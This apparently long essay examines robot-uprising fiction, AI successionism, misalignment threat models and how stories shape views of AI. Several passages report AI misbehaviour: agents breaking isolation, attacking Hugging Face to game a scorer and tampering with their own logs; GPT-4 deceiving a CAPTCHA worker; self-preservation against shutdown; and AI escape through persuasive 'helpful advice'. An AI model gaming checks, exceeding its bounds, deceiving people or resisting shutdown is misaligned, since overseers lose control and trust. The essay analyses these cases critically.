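A robot that appeals to a shared grievance doesn't have to be better than anyone, only wronged.

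Popular Science's essay argues that the robot stories people remember are almost all about slave revolts. It describes HAL as an intelligent being that people own and can switch off, and the replicants in *Blade Runner* as soldiers and sex slaves with abnormally short lives. It compares the Cylons of the 2003 *Battlestar Galactica* to the slaves who followed Nat Turner in Virginia in 1831 and killed 57 white people, including women and children. The essay treats both massacres as a consequence of keeping slaves, though it doesn't excuse them. Molinsky's podcast episode *The Robot Uprising* presents a similar view from Gregory Hampton, a Howard University professor who thinks these stories have more to do with anxieties about slavery than with robots.

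On this reading, a human who joins the robots may be doing what white abolitionists did, which makes the charge of treason much weaker. Some newer stories lead the audience to side with the robots too. Reactor's *In the Battle of Man vs Machines, Are We the Baddies?* (2017) gives the example of Charles Stross's novel *Saturn's Children*, set after humanity has died out. Its heroine, Freya, is an android designed to please humans. She would lose her free will if an experiment to bring them back succeeded, so the reader ends up hoping that it fails. The essay suggests that people may fear the Terminator because it could be right about them.

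A grievance about slavery justifies seeking freedom but not ruling over others, so a human ally should leave Radius once he asks to be master over people. Robots may hold that grievance against the people who own them or profit from them, but not against everyone within range of Ultron's falling city.

The reading doesn't fit every story either. Popular Science acknowledges that nobody in the *Terminator* films mistreats Skynet, and that Colossus reverses the roles, with the machine as the slave-owner who knows best. Bailey calls robots one of the last groups that people may still treat as a "Them", and thinks jokes about an uprising feed the idea that other people's freedom comes at one's own expense. That points to a weakness in the allegory, because a story in which the slaves do exterminate everyone may explain their revolt, but it also confirms what slave-owners said would happen.

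The computer scientist Joanna Bryson wants to keep the robots' grievance from arising. According to *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026), she argued in 2010 that people have a duty not to create machines to which they would owe duties, because such machines would take resources from those who already have claims and might lead people to dehumanise one another. Molinsky adds that Bryson accepts the idea of robots as slaves because she believes they will never be self-aware. If she is right, robots have no side for humans to join. But her argument depends on builders following her advice and being able to tell whether they have. The journalist Erik Sofge, also in Molinsky's episode, worries that giving orders to obedient machines would change people for the worse even if the machines felt nothing.

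Sutton takes nearly the opposite view. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* summarises a talk in which he said that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical and that humans should not resist their rise as successors. The second claim needs its own argument, because a duty not to enslave AI systems doesn't imply a duty to accept them as successors. Radius makes a similar jump when he rejects having a master and then wants to become one himself.

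### People who want a successor

Sutton is one of several people who defend part of the robots' case. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel calls them AI successionists, because they regard AI as humanity's rightful heir and would hand the world over to it even if humans died out. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes an early successionist, the Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec, who believed that human genes "have finally outsmarted themselves" by producing AIs that will replace humanity, and that people should welcome these "children of our minds".

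In September 2025, the market researcher Dan Faggella held a symposium in New York on the "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Samuel reports that Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that AI could remain just a tool. Faggella called him brave and said this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson. *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (Shapiro, 2026) describes Faggella as arguing that humans have a moral duty to bring about a superior species and then step aside. Shapiro used to hold such views.

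In his interview with Patel, Sutton gave four steps towards succession:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that AI or AI-augmented humans will inevitably take over. The last of his four steps, that power goes to the most intelligent, is the most doubtful. The most intelligent people don't hold most of the power in any country, although differences in intelligence between people may be too small for this to be a fair test. The four steps also don't show that succession would be good, and Sutton doesn't claim that they do, since he allows for both good and bad outcomes.

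Sutton's reasons for welcoming AI succession are separate from his four-step argument that it is inevitable. He asks people to take the point of view of the universe, where dust gave rise to stars, stars to planets and planets to life, and life is now giving rise to designed minds. He thinks people can choose whether to see AIs as their offspring and be proud of them. Patel accepts the four-step argument but isn't reassured. He said that the Nazis were human too, and that nobody would happily hand over power to a future generation of them. Sutton also said that any change should be voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with its being inevitable. Krail's offer at the South Pole had the same problem, because he asked people what they preferred after telling them that they must come.

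Musk's position is less clear. For years he warned that humans might turn out to be a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and loads its main system. In October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition" for a bootloader. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) presents the post as a recasting of his old warning. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that the AI researcher Gary Marcus took the post to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Musk didn't say in the post what would happen to the humans.

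Torres separates successionists from people who want to merge with machines or upload their minds, which would amount to converting the whole species. Torres expects both paths to end with the disappearance of biological humans. Merging at least offers people a place in that future, while successionists mostly ask them to accept being replaced, which is closer to asking for surrender than to the robots' invitation.

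One criticism concerns what makes a successor "worthy". Hendrycks points out that an agent who gives equal weight to all wellbeing would accept being replaced by any system that produced slightly more of it. He rejects that attitude because people have reason to care more about the lives bound up with their own. Successionists can call this bias, but then they have to explain why their own preference for intelligence or cosmic progress is any better. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that ideas that make replacement look desirable, heroic or inevitable spread because they relieve the pain of thinking about AI's risks. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that those ideas are wrong.

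The British cybernetics professor Kevin Warwick also expected machines to rule, much as Sutton does, but he described this as a danger. In *March of the Machines* (1997), he argued that firms would keep automating because it was profitable, that arms races would push armies to give weapons more autonomy, and that machines able to modify themselves might come to resist being switched off. He expected humans to become "merely an insignificant historical dot". Reviewing the book in the *New Statesman*, John Durant replied that "we use the machines; they don't use us".

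Some of the people building AI seem to stand somewhere between the two. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who told her that he would prefer a different outcome to permanent rule by an AI, though he hoped the AI would be benevolent. He thought nobody could stop superintelligence any more, and that AI rule was much better than everyone dying. Critics call this attitude "handoverism", and not everyone at the companies shares it. Mowshowitz reports that the AI researcher Jan Leike disavows it, and that his fellow researcher Boaz Barak wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor AI.

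The employee reasons like a recruit who thinks resistance has almost no chance of succeeding, so even a poor place among the robots, with no firm promise, looks worth taking. But that chance depends partly on people like him. Teslo also says, in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, that some people building AI want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own.

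## How the fictional takeover differs from the one researchers warn about

AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes severe harm, up to loss of human control or extinction. Many researchers take it seriously, but few expect anything like Radius's revolt. They worry about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims or uses means that its developers did not intend. Such a system could harm humans as a side effect or because they are in the way.

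### Paperclips, pigs and anthills

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known example in 2003, quoted in *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016). A well-meaning team builds a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any person, but mistakenly gives it the overriding goal of making paperclips. It turns the whole Earth into paperclip factories and then begins doing the same to space. It isn't hostile to people, but it uses the planet they live on.

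Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute defend a similar forecast in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the book's website, they write that if people rush into building smarter-than-human AI, it will most likely use up the Earth "in pursuit of some end" and wipe out humanity in the process.

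People are more of an obstacle in "AI 2027", a scenario that the Chinese news site Huanqiu describes, than in these stories. The developers encourage their system to be honest, complete its tasks and improve itself. When these aims conflict, it reasons in the way that always worked in training and concludes that it should remove the humans.

Eden explains the machines' indifference by comparing it to how people treat animals. Farmers keep pigs in cramped cages because people like bacon, not because anyone wants to enslave pigs. Hunters wiped out the sea mink without meaning to, and road builders don't hesitate to pave over an anthill.

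The machines in takeover stories have a grievance against humans, or at least an opinion of them, but the paperclip maker has no view about who deserves to rule. Its factories would keep spreading even if someone refuted the argument that superior machines should rule, because it never relied on that argument.

Krail tells the staff of the polar base what is about to happen to them and even answers their questions. A misaligned system would gain nothing from explaining its plans while people could still switch it off, so it would do better to keep quiet or go on being helpful.

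In films, the war has to last long enough for the humans to win it. Researchers disagree about how long a real takeover would take. Eden mentions accounts in which the decisive change takes a few hours and others in which it takes decades. The fast versions depend on the intelligence explosion, an idea the mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965, in which machines design better machines, which then design even better ones.

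The system researchers warn about wouldn't need a robot body. It could be software, like HAL or the Entity, though Eden complains that the press keeps illustrating the subject with Schwarzenegger's cyborg face. Takeover stories need humans as enemies, resisters and traitors, but in the researchers' scenario people matter mainly at the start, when they build the system and get its goals wrong, and nobody has to choose a side afterward.

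Some science fiction comes much closer to the takeover researchers warn about. Eden considers the AIs in *2001* and *Ex Machina* subtler and more rational than the usual rebellious AIs in film. He also worries about a well-meaning AI that decides people would be best off on hallucinogenic drugs, which is nearly the plot of "With Folded Hands".

### Eden's case against the uprising

Eden wrote his paper for the Sapience Project, a London think tank, after studying the "technological singularity" for almost a decade. The term refers to a point at which superintelligence would transform human affairs beyond recognition. He reports that nearly all informed writers reject the idea of a robot uprising. They consider it anthropomorphic because it assumes that a machine would develop hatred or a longing for freedom without anyone giving it those feelings. Eden considers the paperclip scenario a more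 likely danger because it doesn't require this assumption.

He also complained that critics kept attacking the plots of films instead of the researchers' argument, and that some even attributed those plots to writers who had disowned them. Readers could then dismiss AI risk because *The Terminator* was silly.

Eden's "nearly all" means less than it seems to, because he decides who counts as informed and seems to treat belief in an uprising as a sign that somebody isn't. His 2016 argument that human traits would have to pop into existence is also dated, because developers now train language models on enormous amounts of human writing, including stories about rebellious machines, which gives human-like behaviour an obvious source.

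An indifferent machine can also look hostile from outside. Eden cites the AI theorist Steve Omohundro, who argued that self-preservation may be a basic drive in certain kinds of advanced AI. A machine usually has to keep running to finish its task, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. The people it fought off might reasonably call that a rebellion, whatever its motive.

### Is the warning itself science fiction?

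Sceptics direct Eden's complaint at the researchers, saying that they have themselves confused films with reality. *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* treats "AI doomsters" as an offshoot of techno-optimism, and traces the optimists' ideas mainly to postwar science fiction, filtered through films, television and comic books. On this view, the two camps are sects that both believe in machines with god-like powers and disagree only about how the machines will use those powers.

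In *AI Apocalypse*, Pallor accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of smuggling "a science-fiction model of mind" into an argument about computation. He points out that no computer program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. This is true but doesn't help his case much, since a machine, like a person, could be dangerous without being able to solve every problem. His better objection is that Yudkowsky and Soares treat a strategic, autonomous mind as the natural result of fast-growing computing power.

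Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes the middle part of the book as a "specific sci-fi story" about how disaster might happen, which the authors offer as one example. They can use a story to illustrate their argument without basing the argument on it. An idea that first appeared in a comic book can still be true, but anyone who takes it from there has to supply the evidence.

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) collects sceptics' objections and responds to them. One is that no clear path leads from current tools to "sci-fi-like horrors". Another is that a catastrophe requires a long chain of events and won't happen if any link fails. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that AI already does harm and grows more dangerous as it becomes more capable. This is a weak answer, because the objections concern extinction, and present harms could grow for a long time without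 leading to it.

Extinction could be uncomfortably likely even if it depended on a chain of doubtful steps. If it required five independent steps, each with a 60 per cent chance, its probability would be about 8 per cent. Few people would board a plane with an 8 per cent chance of crashing. Sceptics can fairly reply that nobody knows the chance of each step is 60 per cent, but nobody knows that it is close to zero either.

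*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues against AI risk more carefully. It says that Good's intelligence explosion has gone sixty years without empirical validation, and it separates observable risks, such as lost jobs and concentrated power, from the speculative risk of a misaligned superintelligence. Kraus's *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025) treats the matter as open. Adam Becker was harsher in *The Atlantic*. According to the encyclopedia entry *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares aren't grifters but "are just wrong", and that they fail to make an evidence-based scientific case.

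Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the cigarette makers of the 1950s, who answered damaging research by calling for more research. He thinks AI companies protect themselves by flooding the debate with possible future dangers. That could explain why a company's executives talk about extinction, but it is a poor explanation for why some other people warn about it.

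In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that his post drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, agreed that AI could kill humanity. He put the odds of that happening within ten years at over 10 per cent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

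Hubinger's number is a personal judgement, as he has no record of past extinctions to calculate it from. His view does show that some people in the field share the fear, not only outsiders influenced by films. But experts disagree, and Gary Marcus, the AI researcher who criticised Musk's post, told Huanqiu's readers that he had seen no particularly credible prospect of AI causing human extinction.

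### Helpers who don't know whom they are helping

An indifferent AI might still need people for a while, since software can't do physical work by itself, and it could pay them to help. Someone who accepts an online job to collect a parcel or set up a server may never learn who the customer is, and has little reason to ask.

An AI could also deceive people. In an often-repeated case, OpenAI's GPT-4 pretended to have poor eyesight so that a person would solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. Huanqiu adds that researchers' prompting later turned out to explain the deception, so the case shows that the trick can work on a person but is little evidence of what the model would have done by itself.

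A third route is politics. An AI could argue for laws, budgets or appointments that gave it more freedom, or it could give the people responsible for it advice, possibly good advice, that had the same effect. Eden mentions the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who doubted that people could safely confine a much faster mind, because it could come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set it free.

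These helpers resemble Gaius Baltar in *Battlestar Galactica*, who thought he was doing his lover a favour, more than Cypher in *The Matrix*, who knowingly betrays his crew for a comfortable life. An AI that hides its purpose would gain nothing by arguing against humanity, and doing so would expose it. It could approach people openly only if they already wanted it to win, as some successionists, who think AI should replace humanity, might. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, these recruits would die with everyone else, so anything the AI promised them would be worth almost nothing.

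### Can an AI talk people round?

Any of this would be easier for an AI that was good at persuasion, and there is now strong evidence that some are. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human, and they measured every effect against a conversation on a neutral topic.

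| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved people | How many more points AI moved them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the topics and had paid time to research them. Forty-three of them spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place, then returned and still lost by about four points. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of humans.

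The AI beat the debaters mostly by writing more. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with a debater's 54, and replied almost at once. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how much people changed their views, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Screenwriters give their machines a short, chilling speech, but a real AI recruiter might do better with many factual claims.

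In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity. Compared with the neutral conversation, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations on policy, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, and they detected no effect on a new donation. This fading matters more for a political campaign, which needs people to stay convinced until they vote, than for a machine that needs somebody to open a door once, as Ava did.

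The experiment is still far from an invitation to betray humanity. The participants had signed up for online studies, were talking to strangers, and risked at most a pound. Researchers chose the aims and told the AI to pursue them, so the results show how well these systems persuade, but not whether one would try to recruit people for its own purposes. Hackenburg and colleagues do mention that a misaligned system could try to persuade the people whose job is to check it.

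### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran hacking exercises with tens of thousands of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then allowed an investigation by two staff from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research. They published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

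Early coverage, including Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, described the agents as stealing the answers to their test. METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Some exercises were impossible by mistake, and agents given those exercises looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer.

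The agents' behavior looks more like the paperclip maker's than Radius's. They pursued a goal that humans had given them, by means that OpenAI did not intend, and treated another company's computers as a resource. They often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but nearly all of them carried on. They were trying to get a good mark, and METR reports no complaint against humanity or attempt to rule it.

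The agents did resemble the fictional robots in showing solidarity, which no one would expect from Eden's indifferent machines. They called one another peers and spoke of a "collective". Some acted as recruiters, urging agents with little time left to try experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own results but help the rest. Like the leaflet in *R.U.R.*, these appeals went only to fellow machines. OpenAI had trained agents to cooperate in certain cases, which may explain the behaviour, but the investigators had no remit to find out.

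One agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another proposed emailing a human researcher to ask for access to some data, but dropped the idea after one of the others vetoed it as an attempt to manipulate a person. METR describes no other plan to approach a human. The hacking itself continued.

None of the agents tried to warn a human, and only a handful considered it. Some tampered with the records of their own actions, but they did this to fool the automatic scorer. Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

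About two weeks after the attack, Bode objected in *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired* that such news stories treat software as human, play down human failures and sell a *Terminator* future in which robots "declare humanity irrelevant". METR's findings support part of this. No agent declared anything of the kind, and people had set impossible tasks and failed to keep the agents apart. But those failures don't explain why so many agents continued after noting that they were out of bounds. In a personal view in Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the incident a major warning shot, and possibly the last.

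The investigators had six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand very long records to read, so they left much of the reading to AI agents. The agents made mistakes, which the investigators sometimes caught late. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also run about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but admit they might not have noticed.

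## The ways a story can change what people think of AI

The AI takeovers that researchers warn about have little in common with those in films, but people may still think of the films. Few people know much about how AI works. According to *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a November 2018 report by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, they judge it by the applications they have used and the stories they have heard about its future. The report followed four workshops that the Society and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge held with more than 150 scientists, scholars, journalists and officials. Its main claim is that stories about AI, fictional or not, influence how people research, receive and regulate it.

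"Influence" can mean at least six things here, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

| Route | What the story does | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Words and pictures | Gives people a name or an image for AI | The name or image appears in fiction first, and people then use it for real machines |
| Expectations | Tells people what AI is like before they meet any | People who have never used AI describe features that only fictional machines have |
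| Cultivation | Shifts a person's picture of the world through long exposure | Heavy viewers drift towards the films' version over years, and nothing else about them explains it |
| Framing | Brings one reading of an issue to mind first | People judge the same facts differently when the story or picture beside them changes |
| Officials' attention | Puts a problem in front of someone with power | Dated records connect the story, the official and a decision |
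| The builders | Affects what engineers want to make | Engineers name the story, and their work or choices would have been different without it |

### Words, pictures and first impressions

The clearest example of fiction supplying a word is "robot", which engineers took from Čapek's play. The phrase "killer robots" is a less clear example. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched in 2013, wants a treaty against weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. Its name is much easier to remember than diplomats' term, "lethal autonomous weapons systems", and anyone who has seen *The Terminator* can picture what the campaign opposes.

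The picture is misleading, though, because the weapons may look like ordinary drones, and campaigners worry about armies using them, not about the weapons turning on armies. The name doesn't have to come from a film either. It joins two common words, and the Royal Society applies it to Talos, the bronze giant of Greek legend who threw stones at invaders off Crete. Fiction probably helped the name catch on, but it would be much harder to show that fiction caused the opposition to the weapons.

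News pictures clearly borrow from science fiction. The Royal Society reports that many British newspapers and news sites illustrate articles about AI safety with the Terminator, a practice Eden had already complained about in 2016. The Society's explanation is mostly economic, because editors are short of time and money, they compete for attention, and a familiar, alarming image is easy to find. The report relies on observations from workshops rather than a count, and the Society recommended a proper study of ten years of coverage.

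Stories can also set expectations, especially when people hear about a technology before they can try it. The blog post *Meryl Alper on Citations and Elision* (ckunzelman, 2016) quotes an article by the media scholar Schulte about the early 1980s, when home computers were spreading but few people had modems. Schulte wrote that most Americans learned about the internet from news reports and popular culture, such as the film *WarGames*, before they used it themselves. The film could therefore have shaped their expectations, though this doesn't show how much they believed.

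The most common false expectation about AI is probably that it will have a body. The Royal Society gives three reasons why fictional machines look like people, none of which has to do with engineering. Humans consider themselves the most intelligent animals and so imagine other minds in their own shape, the machines usually do work that humans used to do, and film and television need actors. Someone watching for a robot soldier would not have recognised the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which had no bodies.

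Expectations of AI can be too high as well as too grim. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the head of the American atomic energy authority, promised that nuclear power would produce electricity "too cheap to meter", and people still cited this as an inflated claim decades later. The Royal Society fears a similar disappointment with AI, in which excessive promises attract money and then damage confidence in the whole field. Strauss was an official making a prediction, so fiction is not the only source of inflated expectations.

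### Cultivation and framing

The American communication researcher George Gerbner developed the idea of cultivation from the late 1960s to explain the effects of television. Programmes contained far more violence than most viewers' lives did, and Gerbner argued that people who watched a great deal came to see the world as more dangerous and other people as less trustworthy. He thought the effect came from repeating the same message in thousands of programmes over many years, so no single programme would matter much.

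Critics objected that people in dangerous neighbourhoods may stay in, watch more television and have good reason to be afraid. Heavy viewers would then be more fearful even if television had no effect. The same problem arises with robot films, because people who already distrust machines may enjoy seeing them defeated.

The Royal Society writes that the *Terminator* franchise "has been shaping the public perception of AI since 1984", which is in effect a cultivation claim. The evidence it offers there is a remark by Lana Wachowski, one of the directors of *The Matrix*, that studios approve new films on the basis of past ones. Her remark explains why there are so many *Terminator* films, but surveys and experiments are needed to show how they have affected audiences.

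Cultivation also needs a fairly consistent message, but not all robots on screen are hostile. C-3PO in *Star Wars* is a nervous translator, and the hero of *WALL-E* collects rubbish. One scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) wondered how people would feel about AI if WALL-E had come before HAL and Skynet, though there is no way to test this.

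Framing works faster and doesn't require people to change their beliefs. A reader who knows that Skynet doesn't exist may still think first of rebellion when a picture of the Terminator appears above an article about software errors. According to the Royal Society's *The stories we all tell about technology* (2017), stories determine what is "salient" about a technology, meaning what people notice.

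The best examples in the 2018 report come from other fields. People who frame climate change as a technological problem tend to look for technological solutions, such as engineering the climate, while those who frame it as an environmental problem look to politics, economics and people's habits. The debate over genetically modified crops became as much about corporate power and the legacy of colonialism as about food safety. In both cases, people could agree on many of the facts and still disagree about what the issue was.

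The Hugging Face incident could likewise be told as a story about rebellious machines, a careless company or badly designed tests. An interviewee in Chubb and colleagues' study suggested checking for such framing by replacing "AI" with "software" and seeing whether the story still makes sense. "Software rejects job applicants" makes sense, but "software resents its makers" does not. The test would have worked better in 2020, when the interviews took place. "Software breaks into a company to find out how its exam is marked" sounds absurd, but it fairly describes what METR found.

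### Reagan and *WarGames*

*WarGames* is the best-documented case of a government taking notice of a film about a dangerous computer. In it, a teenager breaks into the system that simulates wars for US missile command, mistakes it for a game, and nearly sets off a nuclear war. President Ronald Reagan watched the film at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened in American cinemas, according to The War Zone's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously*.

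According to MEL Magazine, Reagan put down his index cards at a White House meeting on 8 June and asked whether anyone had seen the film. Nobody had, so he described the plot to a room of defence experts, who tried not to smirk. He then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could happen. A week later Vessey told him, "Mr. President, the problem is much worse than you think."

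This account comes from the journalist Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*, as do many retellings, including New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018). Kaplan traces a series of memos, working groups and studies from Reagan's question to National Security Decision Directive 145, which Reagan signed on 17 September 1984.

The directive, *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (White House, 1984), is public. In it, Reagan set up a steering group of senior officials, made the director of the National Security Agency the national manager for computer security, and extended protection to sensitive information that was not classified. He listed foreign nations, terrorist groups and criminals as threats. He mentioned neither the film nor teenagers with modems, but this hardly counts against Kaplan,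 because a president would be unlikely to cite a film in a security order.

A more serious difficulty is that the directive continued work begun under PD-24, which President Carter issued in 1977, so the government was already trying to protect its communications six years before *WarGames*. The CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983) appears to be a draft of Reagan's directive, and the agency's catalogue dates it to 1 September 1983. That date fits Kaplan's sequence, but officials who could produce twelve pages within three months of the film had probably been thinking about the problem for some time. Most likely, Reagan's question gave specialists backing for something they already wanted.

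New America reports that members of Congress also watched clips from the film at hearings on an early anti-hacking law, the predecessor of today's Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The clips made the danger vivid, but the lawmakers must already have been interested in hacking to schedule the hearings.

*WarGames* is partly about an AI that can't tell a game from a war, but Reagan asked whether somebody could break into the military's computers. The policy that followed dealt with human intruders and didn't address the machine's judgement. The case shows that a film can direct a president's attention, but that he may take a quite different lesson from it than a critic would.

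Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles, the Strategic Defense Initiative, is sometimes put in the same category, but the novelists involved influenced him through policy reports, not stories. New America traces the plan to a council led by Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle, and reports that Reagan used language from their papers in his 1983 speech announcing it. Reagan's habit of saying that America and the Soviet Union would unite if aliens invaded is closer to the effect of a story, since he greatly admired the film *The Day the Earth Stood Still*. He also raised the idea with Mikhail Gorbachev, who was baffled.

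### The people who build AI

Engineers sometimes name the stories that inspired them. Joseph Engelberger, whose company Unimation made the first industrial robots, credited Asimov's fiction for his interest in robots. When OpenAI presented a more conversational ChatGPT in May 2024, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the single word "her", the title of a 2013 film in which a man falls in love with an AI.

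Such remarks are weak evidence by themselves. Many people read Asimov without going on to build robots, and Engelberger might have gone into automation anyway. Participants in the Royal Society's workshops heard about interviews with AI researchers suggesting that science fiction significantly influences them, but the Society still called for a large survey of how it affects their career choices, research directions and ethical thinking.

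AI researchers have also influenced films. I. J. Good, who proposed the intelligence explosion, advised Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In *Orga is not Mecha*, the literary scholar Heffernan (2023) thinks that Kubrick was "seduced" by a story AI scientists were telling. She also argues that the idea of AI as an existential risk has fictional origins and comes from reading fiction literally. Both claims can be true, but together they make it hard to tell whether the idea began with scientists or with fiction. If HAL came partly from Good, a researcher who remembers HAL when worrying about machines is drawing on an idea that came partly from another researcher.

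(Developers also train their models on these stories, a route that affects the machine directly.)

### Four hopes and four fears

In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Cave and Dihal (2019) surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted the hopes and fears they found into four pairs, each matching a hope with a related fear. An invitation from a machine usually appeals to one of these hopes, and the last column gives examples from the stories above.

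| Hope | Parallel fear | A machine's offer that appeals to the hope |
|---|---|---|
| Immortality, a much longer life | Inhumanity, the loss of one's identity | Krail offers freedom from disease |
| Ease, a life without work | Obsolescence, becoming redundant | The humanoids offer to do everything |
| Gratification, the fulfilment of desires | Alienation, people becoming redundant to each other | Smith agrees to make Cypher rich and famous in a simulation |
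| Dominance, power over others | Uprising, AI turning against humans | The Cylons offer Count Baltar his colony |

"Obsolescence" and "uprising" belong to different pairs, although the robots' speeches combine them. Machines that obey every order can still make a person obsolete, and a reliable off switch would not help her, because her employer would not want to use it. An uprising requires disobedience. In *R.U.R.*, the charge that humans are parasites connects the two.

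Cave and Dihal think that control determines whether people feel the hope or the fear. This fits the last pair best, since the power that makes a weapon attractive also makes it frightening if it changes sides. It is also consistent with an analysis of film subtitles from the Royal Society's first workshop, which found that control, or losing it, was a recurring theme in films about AI. For obsolescence, it matters who has control. The spinners of the 1830s were worried because the mill owners who installed the Iron Man had it well under control.

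The hopes aren't the same for everyone either. *Helen A'Loy and other tales of female automata* responds to Cave and Dihal by reading their scheme in terms of gender, which seems most relevant to the hope of gratification. In *Ex Machina*, the robots exist to satisfy Nathan's desires.

Cave and Dihal also argue that these perceptions affect how people develop and regulate AI, even when they are far from what AI can do. A survey of 300 works can show which hopes and fears recur in them, but not whether regulators act on those hopes and fears. *AI slaves* (2018) has a similar gap. It calls the revolt in *R.U.R.* "obviously influential" on later fears of a robot apocalypse, but its examples are *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* and other fiction, so they show only influence on other writers.

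### Do the stories create the fear or reflect it?

Some scholars doubt that the stories are about AI at all. Hermann (2024), in *AI, science (fiction) and the need for a human-centric approach in academia*, reads Skynet and the machine rulers of *The Matrix* as images of oppressive systems that nobody can oppose or hold to account. On this reading, the stories use AI to express an older fear of being ruled without explanation. Her best example is the 2020 television version of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, which replaces the novel's human world government with an AI called Indra. She suspects that a new film of Franz Kafka's *The Trial* would do the same with the faceless court that prosecutes Josef K.

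Hermann's earlier note, *Beware of fictional AI narratives* (2020), makes a similar point about *Ex Machina*, which she reads as a film about suppression and deception among people. TU Wien's *Fictionalizing the Robot and Artificial Intelligence* goes further, arguing that a film about overcoming prejudice against household robots tells us nothing about future robots because its robots stand for underprivileged humans.

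The Royal Society adds a reason why machines in particular might play this part. People have long justified ruling others, under colonialism and in the subordination of women, by claiming to be more intelligent. The fear that cleverer machines will rule us may come from that history. On this view, Radius uses an argument that humans have used on one another, and audiences recognise it because they know it leads to domination.

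If the stories only reflect fears, the fears should come first, and they should grow when factories close or governments become more oppressive, regardless of what films are showing. Labour history partly supports this, since textile workers resented machines long before there were films about robots. But a story that reflects an old fear can also attach it to a new object. A worker in 1835 feared the mill owner's machine because of what the owner would do with it, whereas someone who has seen *The Terminator* may fear the machine itself.

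Authors also can't control how audiences read their metaphors. Čapek told his London critics that he was more interested in men than in robots, but this made little difference to how they remembered the play. Hermann may be right about what Skynet means, but others in her profession worry about fictional AI because so many viewers take it literally.

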